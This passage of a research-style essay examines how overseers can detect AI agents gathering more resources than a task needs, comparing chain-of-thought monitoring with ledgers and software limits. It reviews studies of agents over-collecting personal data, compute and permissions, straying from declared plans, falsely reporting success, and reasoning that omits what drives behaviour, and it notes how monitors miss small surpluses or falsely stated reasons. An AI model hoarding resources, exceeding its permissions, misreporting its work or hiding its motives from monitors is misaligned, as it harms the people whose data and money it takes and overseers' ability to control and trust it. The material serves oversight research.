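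Testing whether written reasoning is authentic is the hard part. Lanham described the tests available at the time as far from foolproof, and one commenter wondered whether a complete test would be any easier than working out what the neural network was doing internally. Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers, so that they could do less reasoning internally and would depend more on their written reasoning, though this might make them less capable.

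Another commenter objected that an AI system could do great damage as a side effect of a large project without ever thinking about the damage. The overseer would then find no incriminating thought to read and would have to predict the consequences independently. Lanham accepted that the proposal would not catch this. It was meant to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as reasoning about gaining power.

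An agent can gather too much on purpose or by mistake. If it decides to stockpile iron, an overseer might find that decision in its reasoning. The surplus oak logs in White and colleagues' bookshelf episode were probably a mistake, so reading that agent's reasoning for signs of greed would have turned up nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a higher-stakes case, in which an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life. They concede that the agent might keep mining. They expect that it would still write down intelligible reasons, but those would be of little use until someone could read them.

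### The need to reason in text, and the tendency to

Lanham hoped that models could be made to depend on their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that today's models already do for some tasks. They distinguish a need to think out loud, when a model cannot complete a task without written reasoning, from a tendency to do so even when it could manage without.

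The need to write out long reasoning comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes information through a fixed series of layers, from early to late. To run a late layer's result through the early layers again, the model has to write it into the text, which it then reads when producing the next token. The text therefore serves as working memory, like paper for someone doing long division, and a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through it.

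This shows only that some of the reasoning must be in the text. An overseer must also be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be intelligible by default, because models learn to write from human language and tend to use written reasoning much as people do. They add that the incriminating part of the reasoning might still be missing, even on hard tasks.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on how much a model can do without writing anything down. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one readable result and the next. To calculate it, they break the model down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition, and count the operations along the longest path. For the 27-billion-parameter version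 of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, this gives

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length the model can handle, the limit is 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

It is hard to say how much planning would fit into 11,662 operations, since each one is tiny and the figure is an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no computation of very limited depth can solve a standard class of planning problems, in which an agent makes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. From this they infer that a model would struggle to do much planning without writing anything down.

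The limit also depends on which results people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an agent's opaque serial depth has no limit if the agent has a persistent memory that nobody can interpret, because any amount of hidden work could have gone into the memory's contents. Recurrent architectures, which carry information forward internally, also raise the limit. An overseer of a resource-gathering agent should therefore want readable notes as much as readable plans. The figure for Gemma also assumes a reader who sees every token, which an overseer outside the developer usually does not.

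Models' tendency to think out loud is less dependable than their need to. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their intentions, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage", but the researchers don't know how much of this openness comes from need and how much from habit. A habit can change. For instance, if a developer rewarded shorter reasoning, a model might leave out any step it could do without writing it down.

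Written reasoning can also be partly for show. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* examines two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, as they answer multiple-choice questions. The paper estimates the final answer before the reasoning is finished, using several methods that include probes of the models' internal activity. Performative reasoning, in which a model writes as though still deciding on an answer it has already settled on, was common on easier tasks. But when a model wrote "Wait" and changed course, the change did seem to reflect real uncertainty.

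### A long project and one extra stack

The difference between need and tendency suggests which kinds of excessive gathering an agent is likely to explain in its written plans. An agent that decides to collect every diamond within reach has to make the tools, choose where to dig, arrange storage and recover from accidents. Much of this planning depends on earlier results, so the agent would probably have to do some of it in writing, and the planning would be hard to follow if it didn't mention diamonds.

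Taking one extra stack of iron requires almost no planning. The agent is going to the cave anyway, and the model only has to write "mine 67 iron" instead of "mine 3 iron". A model that tends to write out its reasoning may explain the change, but it doesn't have to. If an overseer finds no mention of stockpiling in the reasoning, that is some evidence against a large project but very little against an extra stack.

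Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need written reasoning to do a hard task but not need it for what the overseer wants to know about. They distinguish four levels of necessity, which the table applies to surplus iron.

| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
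| 0 | Possibly nothing | The agent could plan the whole pickaxe without writing any reasoning |
| 1 | The task | It needs a page of reasoning to plan a route to diamonds, then rounds up the iron at the end |
| 2 | The task, with the influence of the surplus inseparable from that reasoning | A preference for iron slightly tilts each choice of route, so that the agent keeps passing iron deposits |
| 3 | A sustained stretch of reasoning mainly about the surplus | It works out how to mine, move and store thousands of ingots |

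Bürger and colleagues found failures at each of the first three levels, in experiments on harmless tasks with open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. In one experiment, models diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, measurements and personal details. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary if a model had less than a 1% chance of a correct diagnosis without it. They then measured how much more often a model was correct when the case included a particular detail, such as the patient's sex. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, and the models almost never mentioned this influence.

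A preference for iron could plausibly likewise affect a gathering plan without being mentioned in it. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become informative at level 3, if the stretch devoted to the surplus is long enough and training has not distorted the text. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

An overseer can partly compensate by checking whether the written reasoning accounts for the amount the agent plans to gather. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning on its legibility and its coverage (roughly, whether it includes the steps that lead to the result). If an agent works out that a pickaxe needs 3 ingots and then plans to mine 67, the text may be legible, but it doesn't cover the reason for the other 64. The overseer can ask about those 64 without having found any sign that the agent intends to acquire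 more than it needs.

This check does not help with small surpluses that build up over many tasks, as with the 40 pickaxes. Each surplus was too small to need any written reasoning, so even an overseer who read all 40 chains of thought might find no mention of a stockpile.

Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought only as an addition to other safety measures, but some evidence suggests that it adds a lot. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. This supports reading the reasoning where an overseer has access to it.

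## The case for watching what an agent acquires instead

An overseer worried about hoarding could count what an agent has acquired instead of reading its plans, which describe only what it intends to take. For an agent outside a game, the count might come from a log of the files and accounts it has opened, or from a bill for computing time. Any such record would work as long as the environment keeps it, because a log that the agent writes itself can contain false entries.

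Counting the items in an agent's inventory also catches excess that its text may not explain or even mention, such as the bookshelf agent's mistaken oak logs, an executor's overrun or the effect of a trained preference for iron.

### A ledger check on the iron pickaxe

The requirement list for the iron pickaxe includes 3 raw iron, and a margin of 4 makes the cap 7. After each step the agent takes, a checking program would do the following:

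1. Read the agent's inventory and the contents of the chests it uses.
2. Convert everything into raw materials, so that a finished iron pickaxe counts as 3 iron.
3. Compare the total for each material with its cap.
4. Halt the agent and alert the overseer if any total is over.

If the program didn't count pickaxes as the iron used to make them, an agent that kept turning its iron into pickaxes would always appear to have little iron. Iron that the agent gives to a teammate also leaves its inventory, so the program should keep a running total of iron mined as well, and let the overseer deduct any iron lost in lava.

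The timing of the check matters too. A single MINDcraft command can collect 64 blocks, so a check after the command would catch the agent only once it was 57 over the cap. A check after every block would stop it at 8. The program could also compare the number in the command with the remaining allowance and block the command if the number is too high, so the agent would take nothing. A number in a command is safer to rely on than a number in a plan because the game acts on the command.

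### PrivacyPeek: information as the resource

A ledger is worth keeping only if agents take more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do so with personal information. Each agent acts as an assistant in a setting such as a hospital or a bank and receives an ordinary request, with no attempt to trick it. Before running any agent, the researchers fixed the minimum scope of each task, meaning the sources, fields and dates it needs. They included an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and they ensured that at least one route to the answer stayed within scope.

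In one task, the agent has to report a patient's blood glucose and HbA1c, a longer-term measure of blood sugar. It can ask the database for those two fields or for the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. A program scores the task by checking whether the agent's tools returned any data outside the task's scope, and ignores what the agent writes. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 requested the whole record but reported only the two laboratory values, so someone reading its answer would have found nothing wrong.

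Zhang and colleagues ran 1,182 such cases on ten agents, built on models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. All ten took information they did not need, at rates from 6.77% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more of the tasks generally took more, with a rank correlation of 0.818. The gap between agents is just as wide when only completed tasks count, so the pattern is not explained by some agents giving up before they have the opportunity to take anything. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It had the second-highest completion rate, at 85.70%, but took unneeded information in only 20.56% of cases. The correlation may not hold for newer models, because the study tested only ten agents, on models from 2024 and 2025.

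Asking the agents to be careful helped somewhat. The strongest of three privacy instructions lowered the rate from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of the five agents that received it, the rate stayed above half its original level.

The scoring allows no margin, so information that would only help an agent confirm its answer counts as out of scope. By the same standard, an agent that needs three pieces of iron to make a pickaxe would take too much if it collected a fourth.

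### How far information resembles iron or computing power

*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists information among six kinds of valuable resource that agents can use, along with computing capacity, credentials and budgets. It makes sense to group them because a task needs a limited amount of each, an overseer can work out that amount without consulting the agent, and any surplus may be useful later.

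But information doesn't come in units that an overseer can subtract. A home address is either in scope or not. When an agent copies information, the owner keeps the original, and the agent can't return the copy as it could return iron. Separate facts can also reveal something sensitive when combined. In one PrivacyPeek case, purchases of prenatal vitamins and baby furniture together suggest that a customer is pregnant.

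Effort may be the most important difference. Requesting a whole record takes no more effort than requesting two fields, while mining another 61 iron takes an agent away from its task. The rates in PrivacyPeek are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent would overmine, though they do show that agents take more than they need when it requires no extra effort.

Computing power is closer to iron, since it costs money and one job's use of it keeps others waiting. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions and a few simulated GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. One task was to decide which of nine optimizers (procedures for adjusting a model as it trains) to adopt under a stated rule. Eight of them failed the rule within their first half hour of training, so a careful engineer would have stopped those runs and finished in 4 hours. Claude Opus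 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end and reached the right answer after 19 hours. It used 70.6 GPU-hours of training, while the rule required 15.4.

Across eight models, agents used 52% of GPU time for work needed for the answer and 22% for unneeded work, and the GPUs sat idle for the rest. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents tended to waste time, so these figures don't show how much agents waste in general. Running too many experiments on GPUs that agents have already been given is also not the same as intending to acquire more.

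The study does show what goes wrong when a ledger is kept without a list of requirements. Efficiency is usually measured as the share of time that GPUs are busy, which was 93% in the 19-hour run. When the researchers told agents to keep every GPU busy, the share of time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%.

Permissions are another resource an agent can take too much of. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a choice of six tools for each task. Any of the six could do the task, but three had narrow permissions and three had broader permissions than the task needed. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. This is roughly the reverse of PrivacyPeek, where the small models took least, so more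 capable models do not reliably take more than they need.

The models in that study also chose broad tools more often after a narrow one failed with a temporary error. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios with each tool's powers stated in its description. This lowered the use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models mainly delayed using a broad tool until they had tried the narrow ones.

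### Limits enforced in software

Because instructions leave so much excess in place, defenders of ledgers prefer limits that ordinary software enforces. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a system that adds up the resources an agent uses and halts it between actions once the total reaches a threshold. The limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so it works equally well whether the agent is honest, confused or pursuing aims that nobody wrote down, and the overseer doesn't have to determine which.

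Software can enforce ownership in the same way. Kanchi (2026) points out in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that organizations usually grant permissions by role and seldom change them, while assignments can change every hour. An agent can therefore do far more than anyone has asked it to. Kanchi tested this with pairs of agents that shared a queue of security incidents. Each agent had one incident to resolve, but its role let it alter any incident in the queue, and some agents interfered with their partner's incident.

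Kanchi then added a program that refused every action on an incident outside the agent's assignment. This design guaranteed that no interference of this kind would get through, and none did in 40 runs with each of three models. The effect on the partners is more informative. Without the program, the partner missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with one model and 14 of 40 with another, but with the program, no partner missed one. The program did not catch harm that agents caused through actions within their own assignments. In Minecraft, a similar program might stop an agent from opening any chest outside its assignment, but it would not check what the agent did with its own chests.

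Zeng and colleagues propose a safeguard, ResGate, that is only partly relevant to hoarding. It is meant to stop outsiders from getting an agent to use its owner's resources for them. Before the agent starts, a small language model identifies what kind of resource a request would use and how. Ordinary code then checks this and the requester's verified identity against a fixed list of permitted uses. ResGate cut the average success rate of improper requests from 84.1% to 23.6%, while agents still completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 90.4% without it. It did worst on improper requests for information, 58.7% of which still succeeded.

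This is good evidence that a fixed list can block many improper uses without interfering with proper ones. But the list checks only who is asking and what kind of thing they want. A player with permission to request an iron pickaxe would pass the check, and the agent could then mine 64 iron.

### The "stay within bounds" dispute

Some people have suggested Minecraft as a test of whether AI systems grasp what humans want, prompted by stories of agents that take instructions too literally. In one, a player asks for wood and the agent chops down the player's tree house because it is made of wood. During an online discussion of such tests, someone mentioned an existing one in which the agent had to stay inside a set area. The person who had started the discussion thought this would reveal very little, because a program could check each move before the game carried it out and block any that crossed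 the boundary. Apart from awkward cases such as a river sweeping the agent out, an agent with this check would score almost perfectly without understanding anything that people care about.

The same objection applies to a ledger. If the player wanted 10 logs and the agent took 10 from the tree house, it has the right amount of the right material. Checking the ledger would catch the mistake only if someone had already listed the house as off limits.

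Another participant replied that staying within bounds is a toy version of most practical alignment work, and one of the first things to get right. Both have a point, because a test and a safeguard have different purposes. We learn nothing about an agent from a test that any agent could pass with the help of a wrapper. An overseer, though, wants a safeguard that works on any agent, even one that understands nothing. But such a safeguard covers only the harms that someone thought to list, and the tree house example shows how easily people leave out what seems obvious to them.

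Reading the plan might not have saved the tree house either. As the objector remarked, the agent would never say it was going to cut the house down. It would more likely write "collect 10 logs". Someone else in the discussion suggested a more mundane explanation: these agents have commands for collecting blocks they have never looked at. A plan would have helped only if it had included the source of the wood.

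### What plan readers say against the ledger

The most obvious complaint about a ledger is that it records a resource only after the agent has taken it. This is a serious problem for money and information, though hardly one for iron, which an agent can put back. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects, from public bug reports, 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. A program that keeps retrying a failed request at a few cents a time can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The catalogue doesn't show how common such overruns are, but Khan found that the usual protections don't catch the spending before the agent commits to it.

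Khan's remedy is to reserve the estimated cost of each request and refuse any that exceeds the remaining budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes a similar approach, reserving the maximum an action could use and adjusting for actual use afterwards. A ledger can therefore be used to stop an action before it happens, as with the refused MINDcraft command. But this depends on a good estimate, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost.

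Reservation also checks only the next action. An agent that intends to mine every diamond within reach may work for hours before it gets the first one, and each action until then might fit its budget. A written plan could reveal the project at the start, when almost nothing would be lost by stopping it.

There is some evidence that consulting people first helps agents stay within their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduced tests based on real cases in which agents exceeded their authority, and scored them from recorded actions. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and that those that asked the user first overstepped less often. The agents that asked may have been more careful in general, so asking may not have caused the difference.

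Plan readers can also object that a ledger doesn't show what a surplus is for. Two agents might each have 24 spare ingots, one because a teammate had asked for a suit of armour and the other because it collects iron. A cap of 7 would halt both, and the overseer would have to find out which one to let continue. The ledger is even less help earlier in the task, because an agent that will stop at 3 iron and one that will carry on to 300 have the same inventory when they pick up the third piece.

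Even a correct entry may not show what the agent has gained. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to spend 20 dollars on a computer that can only read data. The payment, order and receipt are all correct, so a budget check would pass the purchase, but the machine arrives with administrator powers. They propose that software quarantine anything an agent acquires and release it for use only after establishing what it can do. A Minecraft version would put newly mined iron in a locked chest until the overseer opened it. Quarantine prevents misuse of the resource, but the money is already spent.

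The remaining objection is that somebody has to set the cap. Outside Minecraft, no published recipe lists how much of a resource a task needs, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes specifying what an agent may access as an unsolved problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a workflow's owner set its minimum scope with help from a privacy reviewer or another expert, without the agent's involvement. This difficulty isn't a reason to prefer reading plans, because someone who reads "mine 64 iron" needs to know what the task requires just as much as someone who counts 64 iron in a chest.

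Plans and ledgers may work best together. The most direct evidence comes from Pakhomov and colleagues, who had agents first write down which experiments a question needed and which early results would make others unnecessary. Ordinary code then ran the plan, cancelled experiments as they became unnecessary, and consulted the agent only when a result needed judgement. Across five models, this removed more than 80% of the extra time agents took to reach an answer. Running the plan in code guaranteed that it was followed, which overseers of most agents cannot assume.

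A plan could add to a ledger of the agent's acquisitions by showing in advance what the agent will take and explaining what the resources are for. Advance notice is useful only if agents do what their plans say and an overseer can veto a plan in time, and the explanation is useful only if it gives the real reason for gathering. Both depend on whether plans stay informative when developers train the planner.

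## Whether agents do what their plans say

Approving the step "mine 3 iron" limits an agent only if it stops at three. Pakhomov and colleagues could count on this because ordinary code carried out their agents' plans. In most agents, though, the plan is only part of the model's prompt, and nothing forces the next action to match it.

Several studies from 2026 examine how closely agents keep to their plans and whether the plans could have worked. Most of the evidence comes from agents that fix software or do simulated household chores. None of the studies compares the amount an agent gathered with the amount it planned to, so applying their results to iron requires some inference.

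### Minecraft agents whose words and actions diverged

People building Minecraft agents knew that an agent's words and actions could disagree before anyone measured the problem. *Project Sid* (2024), a report on simulated societies of up to about a thousand agents, gives the example of an agent called Abby that uses one language model call to chat and another to choose actions. When another agent, Bob, asks for a pickaxe, Abby's chat call returns "Sure thing!" while its action call returns "explore". Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. Abby isn't deceiving Bob, because neither call received the other's output.

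The designers added a module called the Cognitive Controller, which takes in a condensed version of the agent's state, makes one high-level decision and sends it to the other modules, including the one that writes the chat. They could have had a single call produce both the words and the action, but they thought this would stop working once an agent also had to control its gaze, facial expression and limbs. An overseer of such an agent would do better to read the controller's decision than the chat, because both the chat and the actions follow from that decision.

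*Project Sid* also describes how a false statement can change what an agent does later. An agent that claims to be eating a bagel when it isn't may later read that claim and conclude that it doesn't need to find food. Similarly, an agent mining iron would stop too early if it wrongly recorded three ingots, and would mine more than its plan allowed if it forgot to record the three it had.

Newer agents still make false statements about what they have done. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final boss after 27 hours of play. The agents act by writing and running short programs. One program announced in the chat a success that had not happened. The agent retracted the claim two minutes later and blamed "an unguarded script branch", meaning code that runs without checking that its conditions hold.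 One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. These are two incidents among 229 messages, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But a message such as "I have my 3 iron and am stopping" could be false in the same way.

Faldor and colleagues give an example of a program an agent might write, which walks to certain coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. If an agent used that program to carry out "mine 3 iron", the total would depend on how much ore was nearby, so the agent could mine more than planned without deciding to.

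### Plans in a programming agent's instructions

The largest of the studies, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported software bugs. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agents did not write the plans. SWE-agent's standing instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Liu and colleagues ran the models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations on it.

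To measure compliance, they used software to label each action with the phase it belonged to, and then calculated three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that occur at all. An agent that skips reproduction and validation scores 2/4.
- **Order** is the largest share of the planned phases that first occur in the planned sequence. An agent that writes a test before looking at the code, but does everything else in order, scores 3/4.
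- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together. One extra kind of activity gives 4/5.

The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

This metric works well enough for bug fixing, but it would be a poor measure of resource gathering because it ignores amounts. Suppose the plan for making a pickaxe is to chop wood, mine, smelt and craft. An agent that does these in order but mines 64 iron instead of 3 gets a perfect score of 1. If it also empties a neighbour's chest, its fidelity drops to 4/5, but its overall score drops only to 0.93.

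Compliance varied a good deal between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added activities of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but frequently skipped or reordered phases. The additions were often sensible, such as running the software's existing tests.

With no plan, the agents fell back on habits from training. Devstral-small still mostly went through the standard phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. All four models fixed fewer bugs than they had with the plan. Devstral-small's behaviour is a reason not to read too much into compliance, because an agent that writes "mine 3 iron" and mines three might have mined three under any plan. The overseer would have to change the plan to learn how much it matters.

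When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproducing tests in many runs, though less consistently than with no plan. When they moved the phase to after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to do it before patching. Similarly, if an overseer vetoes part of a gathering plan by crossing it out, an agent with a trained habit of stocking up could still mine the extra iron. An explicit ban might work better than a deletion.

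Liu and colleagues also report that removing a phase from the plan reduced the agents' success more than having no plan. Some of the damage had little to do with planning. DeepSeek-R1 began producing badly formed commands, in 349 cases when the reproduction phase was missing. Still, an overseer who wants the agent to gather less iron should probably lower the number in the step, which leaves the sequence intact, or send the plan back for the agent to rewrite, rather than delete the step.

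Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but it raised only DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the others' about the same. Repeating "3 iron" as an agent mines would be easy, but it might not make the agent stick more closely to that amount. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average, though that comparison is based on only 31 bugs.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

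An agent that gathers resources usually writes its own plan, so one might expect it to follow that plan more closely than someone else's. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this with three recent open models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. Each model wrote a plan for a task, then worked through it in a ReAct loop, one action at a time, with the plan in its prompt.

A rule-based checker compared the plan with the agent's actions. It discarded lines that didn't describe an action and tried to match the rest to what the agent had done. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the checker could score appeared in the planned order. Extra actions between steps did not count against the agent.

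| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs that kept the plan, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text simulation | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |

Oota and colleagues call this the declaration–execution gap, and it widens as plans get longer. On the household chores, the models followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A plan to make an iron pickaxe from nothing has about twelve steps.

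Longer plans have more steps that can go wrong, but this explains only part of the decline. If an agent had an 83% chance of carrying out each step as planned, it would follow about 43% of four- or five-step plans in full and about 30% of six- or seven-step plans. The actual figures for six- or seven-step plans are well below 30%. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and they would use up the agents' limit of 24 actions sooner.

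The percentages are also less exact than they look. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as weakly. It is often unclear whether an agent has followed a loosely worded plan, even to someone looking at both the plan and the actions.

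The checker's more serious limitation for detecting hoarding is that it penalizes missing or reordered steps but ignores additions. In one of the household examples, the plan is to take a pillow to the sofa and then fetch a second one, but the agent issues the command to take the second pillow before delivering the first. The checker's rules allow such extra actions. Under the same rules, an agent that mined its planned 3 iron on schedule and then another 61 would pass, but one that mined the iron before the coal instead of after it would fail. The low figures are therefore good evidence that agents often don't carry out the approved sequence, but they don't measure how often agents take more than they said they would.

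Oota and colleagues also tried replacing the ReAct loop with programs that hand the agent each planned step in turn, so that the plan's structure controls what happens. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household chores rose from 48% to 92% using a program that tried several plans and picked the best result. A program that divided the task into subgoals, without the advantage of several attempts, reached 84%. The same approach could help an agent that gathers resources keep to its plan, provided that each step carries its own limit. An overseer would still need to check the plan again, because one of the programs lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result, and an overseer who approved the first version would not have seen the revision.

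### How long a plan keeps its influence

An agent might stray from its plan because the plan gradually stops affecting its choices. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, on 80 household chores, and asked it early in each run to list the actions it would take. They then replayed the run with the same actions and observations, but with the request and the plan removed from the history. Just before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents its internal activity, and compared the two versions:

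difference = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ is the hidden state with the plan in the history and h₂ is the hidden state without it. The difference is zero if the two lists point in the same direction.

The two versions were practically identical before the plan, as expected. The average difference between them was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, about a quarter as large. A smaller model from the same family showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068.

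Mehta and Datta warn against concluding that the agent forgets its plan after one action. The experiment compares a history that always contains the plan with one that never does, so it doesn't test what happens when an agent loses a plan it once had. Both versions also include the thoughts the agent wrote after making the plan. If a gathering agent wrote "now to the cave for the 3 iron", the limit would appear in both versions from then on, and the difference between them would shrink even though the limit still mattered. Removing the plan also shortens the history and moves the later text to an earlier position, which could affect the hidden state whatever the plan said. In a smaller exploratory test with Qwen3, the difference grew over the run instead of dropping, reaching about 0.13.

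A fading difference isn't a reliable alarm either. In 31 runs that a separate model judged to have strayed from the plan, the difference usually fell below 0.05 before the agent strayed, on average between four and five steps earlier. But this analysis covered only runs that strayed, so it doesn't show how often the same drop happens in runs that stay on course. An overseer outside the developer also usually can't see hidden states.

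In a separate test, Mehta and Datta removed old messages from the agents' history, as developers often do when it gets too long. Agents succeeded in 56.7% of runs with their full history and in 22.0% with only their instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help, with a success rate of 20.7%. The records of individual runs no longer exist, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the gap between full and shortened histories is large.

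A gathering agent could take too much while following its plan exactly if its message history has been shortened. Suppose it can still read "mine 3 iron" but no longer has the messages showing that it has mined three. It may mine three more, and then another three. Repeating the plan would not prevent this, but showing the agent its inventory before each action probably would.

### Plans that could not work as written

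Some plans are impossible to follow. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary language. Each task also had a formal description of which actions are possible in which situations, so software could check every step.

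When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable tasks included an impossible action, depending on the prompt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of these tasks. When the models acted one step at a time, the best result was 40%, although they could check the current situation at any time. They did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

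A Minecraft plan with the same fault might go straight from making a wooden pickaxe to mining iron. An overseer who checked only the amounts would approve "mine 3 iron", and the agent would arrive at the ore with a tool that can't mine it. The agent might then go back for stone, which is harmless, or take an iron pickaxe from someone's chest, and neither step was in the plan the overseer approved.

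The models were even worse at recognizing impossible tasks. They identified these in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), though they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. An agent that behaved this way would probably write a confident plan to mine iron in a cave that had none.

These figures probably make current agents look worse than they are. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of them trained to reason at length. The test also ended as soon as an agent acting step by step tried something impossible, so it doesn't show what agents do after their plan fails. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest having software catch impossible actions before the agent takes them. In Minecraft, an overseer could do much of this check before approving a plan, using the recipes and a list of which tool each ore requires.

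### Innocent and telling departures

Some departures from a plan have an innocent explanation, such as an accident or a lost record. Others are evidence that the agent intends to accumulate resources. An overseer who approved "mine 3 iron" might see any of the following.

The agent mines three iron, loses it in lava, and writes a new plan to mine three more. DEPS is designed to replan after failures like this. After carrying out the new plan, the agent has mined six iron but holds only three. The overseer's original approval didn't cover the second three, but because the agent wrote a new plan before acting, the overseer could approve or reject it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for a language model that grades how well agents follow their plans. The grader assesses revised plans separately from the original, and an agent loses marks if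 it drops its latest plan and skips to a final answer.

In another run, the agent keeps mining because its recent history is full of mining and the limit is no longer in view. It ends up with 20 iron and gives no explanation. The approved plan has completely failed to limit its mining, but the agent may respond well to a reminder or a visible count, and the overseer has little reason to suspect its other plans.

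If the agent notes that it has 3 of 3 iron, and it has everything else it needs for the pickaxe but keeps mining, neither an accident nor a lost record explains the extra mining. The evidence that it is doing so deliberately is stronger if it continues after a reminder or moves the surplus to a chest that the overseer doesn't check. The overseer should stop the agent and afterwards put less trust in the amounts it states.

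An overseer can't always tell from one run whether an agent overlooked a limit or disregarded it. A pattern over many runs is better evidence. Suppose an agent takes a different amount than its plan stated in ten runs, and in at least nine of them it takes more. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

But even a careless agent with no interest in iron would tend to finish with a surplus, because an agent with too little can't make its pickaxe and goes back for more, while one with too much can carry on. A fairer test would compare iron with a material that is about as easy to mine but has few uses. An agent that takes too much of both is probably careless, while one that takes too much of only the iron may be stocking up.

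An overseer can enforce the limit without knowing why an agent departed from its plan. The cause matters only for deciding whether to trust the agent's next plan. Even then, finding no telling departures is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that wants more iron can write the larger amount into its plan, give a false reason for it, and mine exactly that amount.

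## Whether plans give the real reason for gathering

An agent can give a false reason in its plan and still follow the plan exactly. An overseer can also miss something important when the agent is sincere, as in a well-known story about an overeager Minecraft agent.

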